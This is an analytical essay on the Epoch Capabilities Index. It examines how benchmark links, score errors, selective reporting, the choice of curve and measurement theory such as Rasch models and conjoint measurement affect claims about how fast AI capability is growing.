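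Developers rarely publish the number of parameters in their newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The release date accounted for about half the differences in the first factor, and removing its effect lowered the factor's share from 75% to 60%. With only 96 model configurations, the interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points.

Training choices can also make models look more different than they are. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, rank models much more consistently if every model first practises on the task. Some of what looks like a separate skill may just be familiarity with a type of question. Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing benchmarks that leading labs report with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared 0.12 raw units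 (about 3 ECI points) more capable on the reported benchmarks, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

Even so, a summary number can be useful without measuring an underlying cause. No single force sets the price of both bread and haircuts, but a consumer price index still describes roughly how the cost of living has changed. Similarly, the ECI can predict scores on many benchmarks even if no general ability exists inside the models.

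But if some labs began to specialise, the ECI would keep predicting well in a world where one ability drives everything, and would predict worse in the contingent world, where labs have simply been improving everything at once. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow general capability, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they haven't seen its training data. Burnham considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, and sees stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on specialised training data. This is plausible, but developers might also buy such data because training on one task helps with others.

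### Two steady skills and a bent index

A second skill makes the pace of progress harder to measure, even if one number predicts most scores well. Suppose knowledge grows at a constant 1 unit a year and agentic skill at a constant 2. Every test has a slope of 1 in the skill it measures. The index uses only knowledge tests before year 3, both kinds in year 3, and only agentic tests after that.

Two models released in year 3 take both kinds of test, which links the old tests to the new ones. One is a large model, and the other is a smaller version that is 1 unit weaker in both skills. Their log-odds differ by 1 on both the knowledge tests and the agentic tests, so the method gives both kinds of test the same slope. From then on, one unit of agentic skill counts as much as one unit of knowledge did before.

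| Year | Knowledge | Agentic skill | Tests in use | Index for the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Knowledge | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Knowledge | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Knowledge | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Both | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Agentic | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Agentic | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | Agentic | 9 |

The index grows by 1 a year until year 3 and by 2 a year afterwards. The rate of progress seems to have doubled, although neither skill accelerated and every score fits the formula perfectly. If the tests had changed in the opposite order, progress would seem to have slowed. If they had changed gradually, the bend would be spread over several years and look even more like a real acceleration.

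The bend disappears if the large models from years 2 and 3 provide the link instead. They are 1 unit apart in knowledge and 2 units apart in agentic skill, so the agentic tests get a slope of 2. The index then reaches 4, 5 and 6 in the last three years, which is a straight line. Neither version is more correct, because there is no true exchange rate between the two skills, just as there are no true weights for a plain average. The choice of linking models sets a rate by accident.

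The mix of benchmarks in the real index has changed too. The 2025 paper used 38, including older tests of reading and common sense such as LAMBADA and PIQA. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, among them APEX-Agents, which tests multi-step professional work, and EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. In the Policy Lab's data, the eight benchmarks that best define legacy question answering were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier. Nobody has measured how much the best models have improved at it since.

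Ho and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters by repeating the fit a hundred times, each time with some benchmarks dropped at random. The estimated growth of the best models was between 0.43 and 0.64 raw units a year in 95% of the fits, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single benchmark, but it can't rule out the problem in the example. Random removal leaves roughly the same mix of old and new skills at each date, so a bend caused by a shift in the mix would still appear in most of the fits.

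A better check would be to fit a separate index from scratch for each kind of skill, using tests that cover the whole period. If each skill's index followed a straight line over time and only the combined index bent, the changing mix would be the likely cause. Epoch AI's domain indices don't work for this check because they take their difficulties and slopes from the general index.

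## How firmly are old and new benchmarks joined together?

The example of two steady skills assumed that every score was accurate, and even then the choice of linking models could bend the curve. Real scores also contain errors, and a long curve depends on a limited number of models that took both older and newer tests. If those models' scores are wrong, the position of every model beyond them is wrong too.

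### One wrong score in a chain of three benchmarks

Suppose three benchmarks, Old, Middle and New, all have a slope of 1, and Old has a difficulty of 0. Four models come out a year apart. Model 1 scores 50% on Old, so its capability is 0. Model 2 scores 88% on Old, which puts its capability 2 units above Old's difficulty. It also scores 50% on Middle, so Middle has a difficulty of 2. Model 3 scores 88% on Middle and 50% on New, and Model 4 scores 88% on New.

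Suppose a tester ran Model 2 on Middle with poor software, and the model scored 38% instead of 50%. Middle would then appear half a unit harder than it is.

| | Capability if all scores are right | Capability with one wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Model 4 | 6 | 6.5 |

Models 3 and 4 each end up half a unit too high, although nobody made a mistake in testing them. The yearly gains are now 2, 2.5 and 2, so progress seems to speed up for a year. The distance between Models 3 and 4 is still correct, because the error raised both by the same amount.

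Extra linking models make the link more accurate when their errors are independent. If four models had taken both Old and Middle, with independent errors of this size, the link would typically be off by a quarter of a unit. But if all four ran on the same poor software, averaging their results would not remove the error it caused. Errors also build up along a chain. After nine independent links that are each typically off by 0.1, the last benchmark is typically off by 0.3. A wrong slope does more damage because it changes the size of the unit, so the error grows with distance.

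Each model has about seven scores, so the real data form a web rather than a single chain. The danger is greatest where two well-connected groups share few results. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, the internal and public data are so sparsely linked that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

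### Few models from before 2023

The main analysis by Ho and colleagues starts in 2023 because they had only a handful of earlier models. The public index also leaves those models out. In the discussion below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it could technically include them, but their scores would be noisy estimates that could mislead.

Adding the early data, about 100 scores, lowered the estimated growth of the best models from 0.55 to 0.42 raw units a year, or from about 13 to 10 ECI points. Progress may really have been slower before 2023, but a bad link between early and later models could also lower the estimate.

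In this longer analysis, GPT-3 has a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 has 1.62 and GPT-5 has 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the progress less noticeable, or that the estimates for the early models may be unreliable.

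The second explanation is quite possible. The two steps would be equal if GPT-3's true capability were 0.38 units (about 9 ECI points) lower than estimated. Models from 2023 with a similar capability have 90% intervals that reach about 8 points below the estimate, and GPT-3 has less data than most of them.

### New benchmarks with scores near zero

Many current models have taken the newest benchmarks, but nearly all of them score close to zero on the hardest ones. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark, and a model with an ECI of 155 scores 4%. The curve through these two points reaches 50% at an ECI of 177, so that is the benchmark's estimated difficulty. If the stronger model's score changes by a single percentage point, the estimate changes a lot:

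| Stronger model's score | Slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.08 | 197 |
| 4% | 0.14 | 177 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 171 |

A score that is one point too high lowers the estimated difficulty by about 7, while a score one point too low raises it by about 20. The estimate is therefore too high on average, even if errors in both directions are equally likely. When the Bayesian version has few scores, it assumes a typical slope, which rules out the most extreme curves but can't identify the real one.

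At 13 ECI points a year, 20 points is a year and a half of progress, so a forecast of when models will solve half of such a benchmark could be far too late. The capability estimate for the first model to do well on it may also be too high. Once several models score in the middle of the range, the benchmark's difficulty becomes much easier to estimate, and the capability estimates for models that have already taken it change too.

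### Faulty questions

At the top of the range, the main problem is questions that no model can get right. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key, so that even a perfect model scores 90%. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions scores 81%, and one that solves 99% of them scores 89%. Their log-odds on the sound questions differ by 2.4, but the log-odds of their published scores differ by only 0.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, an improvement of 24 points would look like one of 6.5 points. The ECI's formula can't correct this, because its curve always rises towards 100%.

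Correcting a benchmark's faulty questions makes scores jump even though the models haven't changed, as happened on FrontierMath in June 2026. If an index treated both versions as one benchmark, models tested only on the corrected version would look more capable than they are. It is safer to count the versions as two benchmarks and link them through models tested on both.

Faulty questions can also favour weaker models over better ones, according to a news article from Stanford (2025). If the answer key is wrong, for example, a model that makes the same mistake as the question's author gains a point, and a model that solves the problem correctly loses one.

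OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test that Epoch AI runs itself, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls this the most visible case of a wider problem with contamination and wrong answer keys. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. An index could use those second scores to link old and new benchmarks more reliably.

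In October 2026, Epoch AI launched its own audits, called Benchmark Reviews (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They classify each benchmark as "verified", "flawed" or "not enough information". Such audits can show which links between old and new benchmarks to distrust, but removing a flawed benchmark also removes a link, and some periods may have few others.

### Prompts, tools and budgets

Two testers can get different scores from the same model on the same questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI study that compared four popular programs for running benchmarks. The programs use different prompts and temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. One model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold (the software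 that lets a model read files and run commands) shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A rise in score from 74% to 80% corresponds to 1.6 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 4 on one as gentle as WeirdML. Such differences mostly average out across a model's benchmarks if they are random. But if testers give each new generation better tools and larger computing budgets, the differences don't average out, and part of the index's growth comes from changes in testing.

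Whether that part is an error is debatable. A new model may benefit from a large budget that would have done little for an old one, in which case its higher score reflects a real improvement. To find out, testers would have to rerun the old models under the new conditions, which few people have a reason to pay for.

Epoch AI publishes the full model outputs from its own runs, which makes mistakes easier to find, but many of the scores in the index come from other testers.

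### Selective reporting and training for the test

Developers don't seem to exaggerate the scores they publish, at least on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared their figures with its own for one model per developer:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

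None of these differences is larger than the standard error, and Mistral's own figure is the lower of the two. But comparing published scores can't show how many bad results developers left out. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten benchmarks, its scores scatter by about 10 percentage points around their expected values, and the developer publishes the best five. Those five scores will be about 7 points too high on average, even if each one is accurate.

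If all developers had always been equally selective, old and new models would benefit equally and the growth rate would hardly change. The trend becomes distorted if developers grow more or less selective over time.

The same is true of training aimed at particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weights models do more of this. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the leaders. Ho and colleagues tried to limit the problem by leaving out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many designed only for SWE-bench Verified.

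They also looked for signs of such training in the data. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had reported a score on it. To compare benchmarks of similar difficulty, they kept only those created since 2024, and chose nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten that no developer had reported. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, and repeated the comparison with different benchmarks as the anchor.

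The 0.12-unit advantage on reported benchmarks equals two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two groups a hundred times for each anchor. The p-value, which is the share of random splits that produced a difference at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference is not statistically significant.

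The test could easily have missed a real effect. With so few benchmarks, the difference would have had to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The difference is also an average over all models, so it might barely change if only one or two developers trained heavily for the benchmarks they report. Developers may also train on tasks similar to those in benchmarks they don't report, which would raise both groups of scores and hide the effect.

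More fundamentally, the method cannot distinguish an easy benchmark from one that every developer has trained for. Suppose two models have capabilities of 1 and 2, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2. If special training adds 0.5 to both models' log-odds on that benchmark, its estimated difficulty drops to 1.5 and the models' estimated capabilities stay at 1 and 2. The test can detect special training only if some models benefit more than others.

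The study covers only recent benchmarks, so it also provides no evidence about GSM8K, MMLU and the other older tests that link the early part of the curve. It doesn't cover the models of 2026, which had not yet come out.

### Changing the anchor and dropping benchmarks

Replacing WinoGrande with another benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates very little, but this is weak evidence that the old and new benchmarks are firmly linked. Apart from the effect of the penalty on large numbers, changing the anchor only changes the scale's zero and unit, so the results would agree even if the links were bad. The check mainly shows that the penalty has little influence.

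The hundred fits in which Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random are a better test because they remove some of the links. Their median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, or about 10 to 15 ECI points a year.

The 95% confidence interval for the full set is about as wide, at 0.45 to 0.67, but it reflects the scatter of the best models around a straight line, which is a different source of error. If the two sources were independent, the combined range would be roughly 0.40 to 0.70. That range still leaves out errors that most benchmarks share, such as those caused by a general increase in computing budgets, because dropping any particular benchmarks doesn't remove them.

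Ho and colleagues also varied the minimum number of benchmark scores a model needed to be included. Most estimates hardly changed, but a lower minimum gave more models implausibly high or low capability estimates. We would expect this if models with few scores are poorly linked to the rest.

### How uncertainty grows away from the anchors

The following scores and 90% intervals come from Epoch AI's release of September 2026, before it switched to the Bayesian method:

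| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | April 2023 | 54 | 33 to 72 | 39 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96 | 86 to 103 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none (anchor) | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 to 144 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 | 6 |

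The intervals are widest for the weak early models, which are far below both anchors. Distance isn't the only cause, because GPT-4 is closer to an anchor than Claude Fable 5 is but has a wider interval. Qwen3-Max, at 144, lies between the anchors, but its interval runs from 141 to 158, perhaps because it has few informative scores.

The uncertainty in GPT-4's score affects the estimated growth rate. The index rose 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in a little over three years, or about 11 points a year. The average would be 13 points a year if GPT-4's true value were at the bottom of its interval, and 10 if it were at the top.

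Comparisons between models of the same generation are more reliable than these intervals suggest. They have usually taken many of the same benchmarks, so an error in an older link moves their scores up or down together, as it did for Models 3 and 4. The new Bayesian method accounts for this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, and 72% that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

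### Why old scores change

New results can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In the 2025 paper, for example, GPT-4's score rose from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5's fell from 2.65 to 2.61 when Ho and colleagues added the models from before 2023. The gap between the two scores shrank by 6%.

The public index fixes GPT-5 at 150, so such a change alters the other models' scores. If new results widened the raw gap between the two anchors by 5%, Claude Fable 5 would lose 1.5 ECI points and StableLM would gain 3.6.

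GPT-5 nano's ECI was 138.8 in an earlier release, quoted in Epoch AI's guide to interpreting the index, and 141.1 in the September 2026 release. The reasoning setting may explain part of the difference, since the earlier value is for "high" and the later one doesn't specify a setting.

Comparing scores from before and after the November 2026 change of method requires particular care. Bogaart and colleagues report that models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average, but individual scores can shift more. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rose from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 in the November release. The new method may not be the only reason for the rise, since Epoch AI may also have added benchmark results in the meantime.

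Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. Its lead over Astra is 5 points if both scores come from the November release, but 8 points with Astra's old score. The extra 3 points equal almost three months of progress at 13 points a year, and they would appear at the end of the trend line, where people look for signs of a speed-up.

Anyone combining two releases can first compare the scores of models that appear in both. If all the scores shifted by about the same amount, subtracting that amount is enough. If the newer models' scores shifted more than the older ones', the estimated growth rate has changed too, and the whole trend should come from a single release.

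## Are equal steps on the scale equal gains in capability?

A claim about the pace of progress requires not only accurate scores and firm links between benchmarks, but also that equal distances on the scale represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says they do, at least in theory, so a 10-point jump should be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The unit is arbitrary, so the steepness of a trend line means nothing on its own, but Epoch AI treats a change in steepness as a sign of faster or slower progress. It also warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

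In the formula, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the gain starts. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope.

We can't use a single benchmark to check whether equal steps are equal gains across the whole scale. On ARC-AGI, for example, the formula predicts a score below 0.1% for both a model at 100 and a model at 110. In practice, a gain low on the scale shows up on older, easier benchmarks, and one high on the scale shows up on newer, harder ones. To call the two gains equal, we have to assume that the response curve, which gives the expected score at each level of capability, has the same basic shape on all the benchmarks.

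### The same scores on another scale

Suppose we replace every capability *C* with *c* = *g*(*C*), where *g* is any strictly increasing function, and transform the difficulties in the same way. To find a model's expected score, we convert *c* back to *C* and read the score from the old curve. The curves may look different on the new scale, but they predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so more data can't help us choose between the two scales.

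The redrawn curves need not be more complicated either. Let *c* = exp(*C*) and *d* = exp(*D*). Then

exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)) = (*d*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup>

and the expected score becomes

1 / (1 + (*d*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup>) = *c*<sup>*α*</sup> / (*c*<sup>*α*</sup> + *d*<sup>*α*</sup>)

With a slope of 1, this is *c* / (*c* + *d*), so a model whose capability is three times the difficulty scores 75%. Rasch wrote his model in this form, and van der Linden and Barrett (2015) treat it as a well-known alternative to the logistic version in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*.

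The table below starts from GPT-4's raw capability of 1.60 and adds the estimated 0.55 units a year. The last column gives the expected score on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.15 and a slope of 2.

| Year | *C* | exp(*C*) | 1 − exp(−*C*) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 8.6 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 14.9 | 0.93 | 75% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 25.8 | 0.96 | 90% |

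All three versions of capability give the same scores. In year 2, for example, the exponential version gives 14.9² / (14.9² + 8.6²), which is 75%. But *C* rises steadily, exp(*C*) grows by 73% a year, and 1 − exp(−*C*) approaches 1 but never passes it. Whether AI progress looks steady, explosive or nearly over therefore depends on which version is used.

Even the 73% yearly growth depends on our choice of scale. If we use exp(2*C*) and halve the slopes, capability triples every year and the predicted scores stay the same.

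Frederic Lord came to this problem for a practical reason. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes in all six of his data sets. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and got rid of it by transforming the ability scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, quotes the transformation from the version that Lord published in 1975. The new ability was proportional to

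−0.27 + 1.17*C* + 0.225*C*² + 0.029*C*³

with the coefficients rounded here. On the new scale, the step from 1 to 2 is about twice as large as the step from −1 to 0. Lord saw no firm reason to prefer either scale.

### What the logistic curve settles

Choosing a scale is still different from making a claim about the world, as Birnbaum explained in *Some Latent Trait Models*, one of his 1968 chapters. If we have only one question, we can draw any rising curve we like for it, and that curve defines the ability scale. Once the scale is set, we have to find out how likely people at each point on it are to answer a second question correctly. The assumption that every question has a logistic curve on the same scale could therefore be false.

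If we do accept the logistic curve, we can choose only the scale's zero and unit. Van der Linden and Barrett prove this for models with slopes and guessing floors. Two logistic fits predict the same scores only if *α*(*C* − *D*) is the same in both for every combination of test-taker and question. The new distances between capability and difficulty must therefore be a fixed multiple of the old ones. Exponentiating the scale breaks this rule because the distances from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, which were equal, become 1.7 and 12.7.

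Ho and colleagues therefore mention only the zero and the unit as undetermined, which is correct as long as we keep their formula. The ECI is then linear in the log-odds of success on benchmarks, after adjusting for each benchmark's slope. But Epoch AI's word "impressive" suggests something broader, and the formula alone doesn't establish whether a fixed gain in log-odds is always equally impressive.

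### A straight line fits almost as well

Ho and colleagues tested one alternative to the logistic curve, a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%, and fitted both to the same scores. The clipped line has sharp corners at those limits, which the logistic curve smooths.

| | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Average squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC | −6,490 | −6,472 |
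| BIC | −5,178 | −5,159 |

The clipped line does slightly better on R² and average squared error. AIC and BIC, two standard measures that combine quality of fit with a penalty for complexity, favour the logistic curve (lower is better). Both versions estimate the same number of parameters, so their penalties are equal, and a difference of 18 in either measure corresponds to a squared error only about 1.4% smaller, which is small enough to call the two fits tied.

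The two shapes can nevertheless imply quite different distances between models. Here are invented scores for the best model in three successive years:

| | Scores | Gains on a straight line | Gains on a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 50%, 80%, 95% | 30 points, then 15 | 1.39, then 1.56 |
| Hard benchmark | 5%, 20%, 50% | 15 points, then 30 | 1.56, then 1.39 |
| Average of the two | | 22.5 points each year | 1.47 each year |

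With only the easy benchmark, the straight line would make the second gain half as large as the first, while the logistic curve would make it slightly larger than the first. With both benchmarks, the disagreement disappears, because one benchmark flattens out where the other becomes steep. The choice of curve therefore matters less where many benchmarks of different difficulty overlap. It matters most at the ends of the scale, including for the newest models if few benchmarks are hard enough for them. Ho and colleagues compared how well the two curves fit, but that comparison doesn't show how far apart each curve places those models.

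The tie shows that good predictions are no reason to prefer the logistic curve to a straight line, which predicts equally well but implies different distances. It has no bearing on the choice between *C* and exp(*C*), which fit the data identically and would do so even if the logistic curve had predicted better than every alternative.

### Equal steps without a chosen curve

The best defence of equal steps is a theory called additive conjoint measurement, which doesn't start from a curve. We can compare lengths by laying two rods end to end and checking whether together they match a third. We can't combine the abilities of two people or two AI models this way, so for a long time many researchers concluded that mental abilities could have only an ordinal scale. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that interval scales are possible without such an operation.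 Their theory applies when two things jointly produce a result, such as a model's capability and a question's difficulty.

Suppose Model 2 has the same chance of solving a hard question as Model 1 has of solving an easy one. The step from Model 1 to Model 2 then exactly offsets the switch from the easy question to the hard one. If Model 4 also has the same chance on the hard question as Model 3 has on the easy one, the step from Model 3 to Model 4 offsets the same switch. We can therefore call the two steps equal without giving any model a number or choosing a curve.

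This works only if other pairs of questions lead to the same conclusion. The simplest requirement is that a model that does better than another on one question never does worse on a different one, and that a question that is harder than another for one model is harder for all of them. Measurement theorists call this monotonicity, independence or single cancellation.

Double cancellation is more demanding. Take three models with capabilities *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub>, and three questions X, Y and Z with easiness *x*, *y* and *z*. If capability and easiness simply add up, then:

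- Model 2 does at least as well on X as Model 1 does on Y if *a*<sub>2</sub> + *x* ≥ *a*<sub>1</sub> + *y*.
- Model 3 does at least as well on Y as Model 2 does on Z if *a*<sub>3</sub> + *y* ≥ *a*<sub>2</sub> + *z*.

When we add the two lines, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *y* appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is *a*<sub>3</sub> + *x* ≥ *a*<sub>1</sub> + *z*, so Model 3 must do at least as well on X as Model 1 does on Z. The following chances of success break this rule:

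| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Model 3 | 55% | 70% | 80% |

No three capabilities and three difficulties can reproduce this table by simple addition, even if we rescale the percentages while keeping their order. This is true even though the models are in the same order on every question and the questions are in the same order for every model. Model 2 scores higher on X (35%) than Model 1 does on Y (30%), and Model 3 scores higher on Y (70%) than Model 2 does on Z (65%). If the scores came from simple addition, these two results would together require Model 3 to score higher on X than Model 1 does on Z, but Model 3 gets 55% on X and Model 1 gets 60% on Z.

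Under the Rasch model, the log-odds are *C* − *D*, so the true chances of success always satisfy both conditions. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, therefore present it as a practical version of Luce and Tukey's theory that can cope with chance errors. (The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A table can pass both and still not be additive.)

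Conjoint measurement also gives an answer to Lord. Ballou argues that a scale is not ordinal just because a transformed version fits equally well. Transforming *C* to exp(*C*) loses information, because equal steps on the new scale no longer make up for the same switch of questions, as they do on the scale of *C*.

### Parole records and Danish recruits

Perline and colleagues tried this on two datasets. The first covered 490 people and came from a scale that the United States Board of Parole used to predict whether released prisoners would keep to the terms of their parole. The scale recorded nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether a prisoner had finished school or had a history of drug use. The second came from an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits, which Rasch had used to illustrate his own model.

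For each data set, a program searched for the monotone transformation that made the table of success rates as close to additive as possible. The researchers then compared the resulting abilities with those from the Rasch model and counted how often double cancellation failed in the direction that is harder to satisfy.

| | Parole records | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of double cancellation | 24% | 11% |
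| Remaining misfit after the best transformation ("stress") | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Correlation with Rasch abilities | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The recruits' answers came much closer to an additive pattern than the parole records did. Still, 11% is high compared with the 0.2% to 2.6% that Perline and colleagues quote from an earlier study of loudness. Some failures must be due to chance, since most groups in the parole table had 40 to 90 people, and a percentage based on 64 people can easily be off by 6 points.

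The correlations are weaker support for the Rasch scale than they seem. A program that was free to choose any transformation ended up with almost the same abilities, but the correlation was just as high for the parole records, which fit the theory badly. Correlations are also a poor test of spacing. If we spread models evenly between GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, their values of *C* and exp(*C*) have a correlation of 0.99, although a small step near GPT-5 counts 2.9 times as much on the exponential scale as the same step near GPT-4.

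Newer methods take chance errors into account. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a Bayesian method for testing the conditions and applied it to a reading test intended to have equal intervals. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* notes that researchers often assume interval scales but rarely verify them, and examines how such checks perform with 250 and 1,000 test-takers. The 2025 version of the ECI had 179 models, most of which lacked scores on most benchmarks, so a check on its data would probably have little statistical power.

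### When benchmarks have different slopes

The ECI formula can't satisfy the simple conditions because benchmark curves with different slopes cross. WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for models with an ECI below 145.4 and harder for models above it, so no single order of difficulty holds for all models.

As a result, a switch between the two benchmarks can't serve as a yardstick. The table shows how capable a second model would have to be to score as well on ARC-AGI as the first does on WeirdML:

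| ECI of first model | Its score on WeirdML | ECI needed for the same score on ARC-AGI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 139.5 | +9.5 |
| 140 | 39% | 143.3 | +3.3 |
| 160 | 76% | 151.0 | −9.0 |

If two steps are equal when they offset the same switch to ARC-AGI, then the 9.5 points from 130 to 139.5 equal the 3.3 points from 140 to 143.3, which contradicts the scale. For a model at 160, the switch even makes the test easier.

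Ballou thinks a model with unequal slopes can also produce an interval scale, although some followers of Rasch conclude that only a model with equal slopes can. A theorem in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz and colleagues, covers cases in which a third factor multiplies the sum of two others, just as the slope multiplies *C* − *D*. Roughly, we sort the questions into groups with equal slopes, apply the simple method within one group, and check that the other groups lead to the same scale apart from its zero and unit. If the stricter conditions for this hold, capability has an interval scale even though the curves cross.

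In principle, this could support treating equal steps on the ECI as equal gains in capability. But the 2025 fit gave each of its 38 benchmarks its own slope, so there are hardly any groups to compare, and slopes tend to be the least reliable estimates in such models. Ho and colleagues didn't include a test of this kind in their robustness checks.

Ballou doubts that real test data ever meet the conditions exactly. Each person answers too few questions to reveal most violations, and guessing on multiple-choice questions can disturb the pattern. Makers of school tests also discard questions that don't fit their chosen model, so a good fit partly reflects that selection. Epoch AI chooses benchmarks for other reasons, such as economic value and wide use, so a good fit is less likely but would be more informative.

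### Is capability a quantity at all?

Conjoint measurement can fail because the data are noisy or, more fundamentally, because the thing being measured has only an order. Capability might be like military rank, where a colonel outranks a major and a major outranks a captain, but there is no fact about which gap is larger.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accuses psychometricians of ignoring this possibility. He calls a science pathological when its mainstream accepts a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it and without noticing the omission. He argues that psychometrics does this with the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantities, with real distances as well as an order, and that psychometricians hardly recognise it as a hypothesis.

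Defenders of item response theory reply that they do test whether ability is a quantity, but only together with other assumptions. The Rasch model also assumes that ability combines with difficulty by subtraction and that the answers are otherwise independent. If the model fits badly, at least one of these three assumptions is wrong. Physicists also usually test several assumptions at once. On this view, a good fit is indirect evidence that ability is a quantity, much as a theory's success is evidence for the unobservable things it posits.

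This is a reasonable reply to the charge that nobody tests the hypothesis, but the tests may be too weak to settle whether it is true. A logistic curve and a clipped line fit the benchmark scores equally well, and the parole records produced a neat scale even though they failed the cancellation test in about a quarter of cases. An attribute that has only an order, plus some randomness, could pass many of the usual checks.

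Michell has also pointed out what *IRT Measurement Models for Conjoint Analysis* calls the "Rasch paradox". Removing error normally makes a measurement more precise, but the distances on a Rasch scale come from randomness, since they depend on how often a weaker person succeeds where a stronger one fails. If we removed all randomness from a test, everyone whose ability was above a question's difficulty would solve it, and everyone below would fail. We could tell that someone who solved the seven easiest questions was better than someone who solved only the six easiest, but not by how much.

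If two chess players are close in strength, the weaker one wins fairly often, so we can learn something about the gap between them from how often upsets happen. But to turn that frequency into a distance that we can compare along the whole scale, we have to assume that chance affects results equally everywhere on it, apart from differences in slope.

For whole benchmarks, the distances also depend on the mix of question difficulties. Even if every question were all-or-nothing, a benchmark score would rise gradually as models solved more questions, and the shape of the curve would depend only on how many questions there were at each level of difficulty. A slope can't correct for questions that bunch together, as in the earlier example of a benchmark with only easy and hard ones. What counts as an equal step on the ECI may therefore partly depend on how people write benchmarks.

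### The case that there is no good y-axis

Some critics of AI trend charts go further and argue that general capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which every one-unit step is the same amount of improvement. Their objection would stand even if the ECI passed every test of conjoint measurement, because it would then be a sound scale only for success on benchmark questions. People who ask how fast AI is improving usually mean something wider, such as what it can do at work or in research. Benchmark success probably rises with that wider capability, but not necessarily in proportion.

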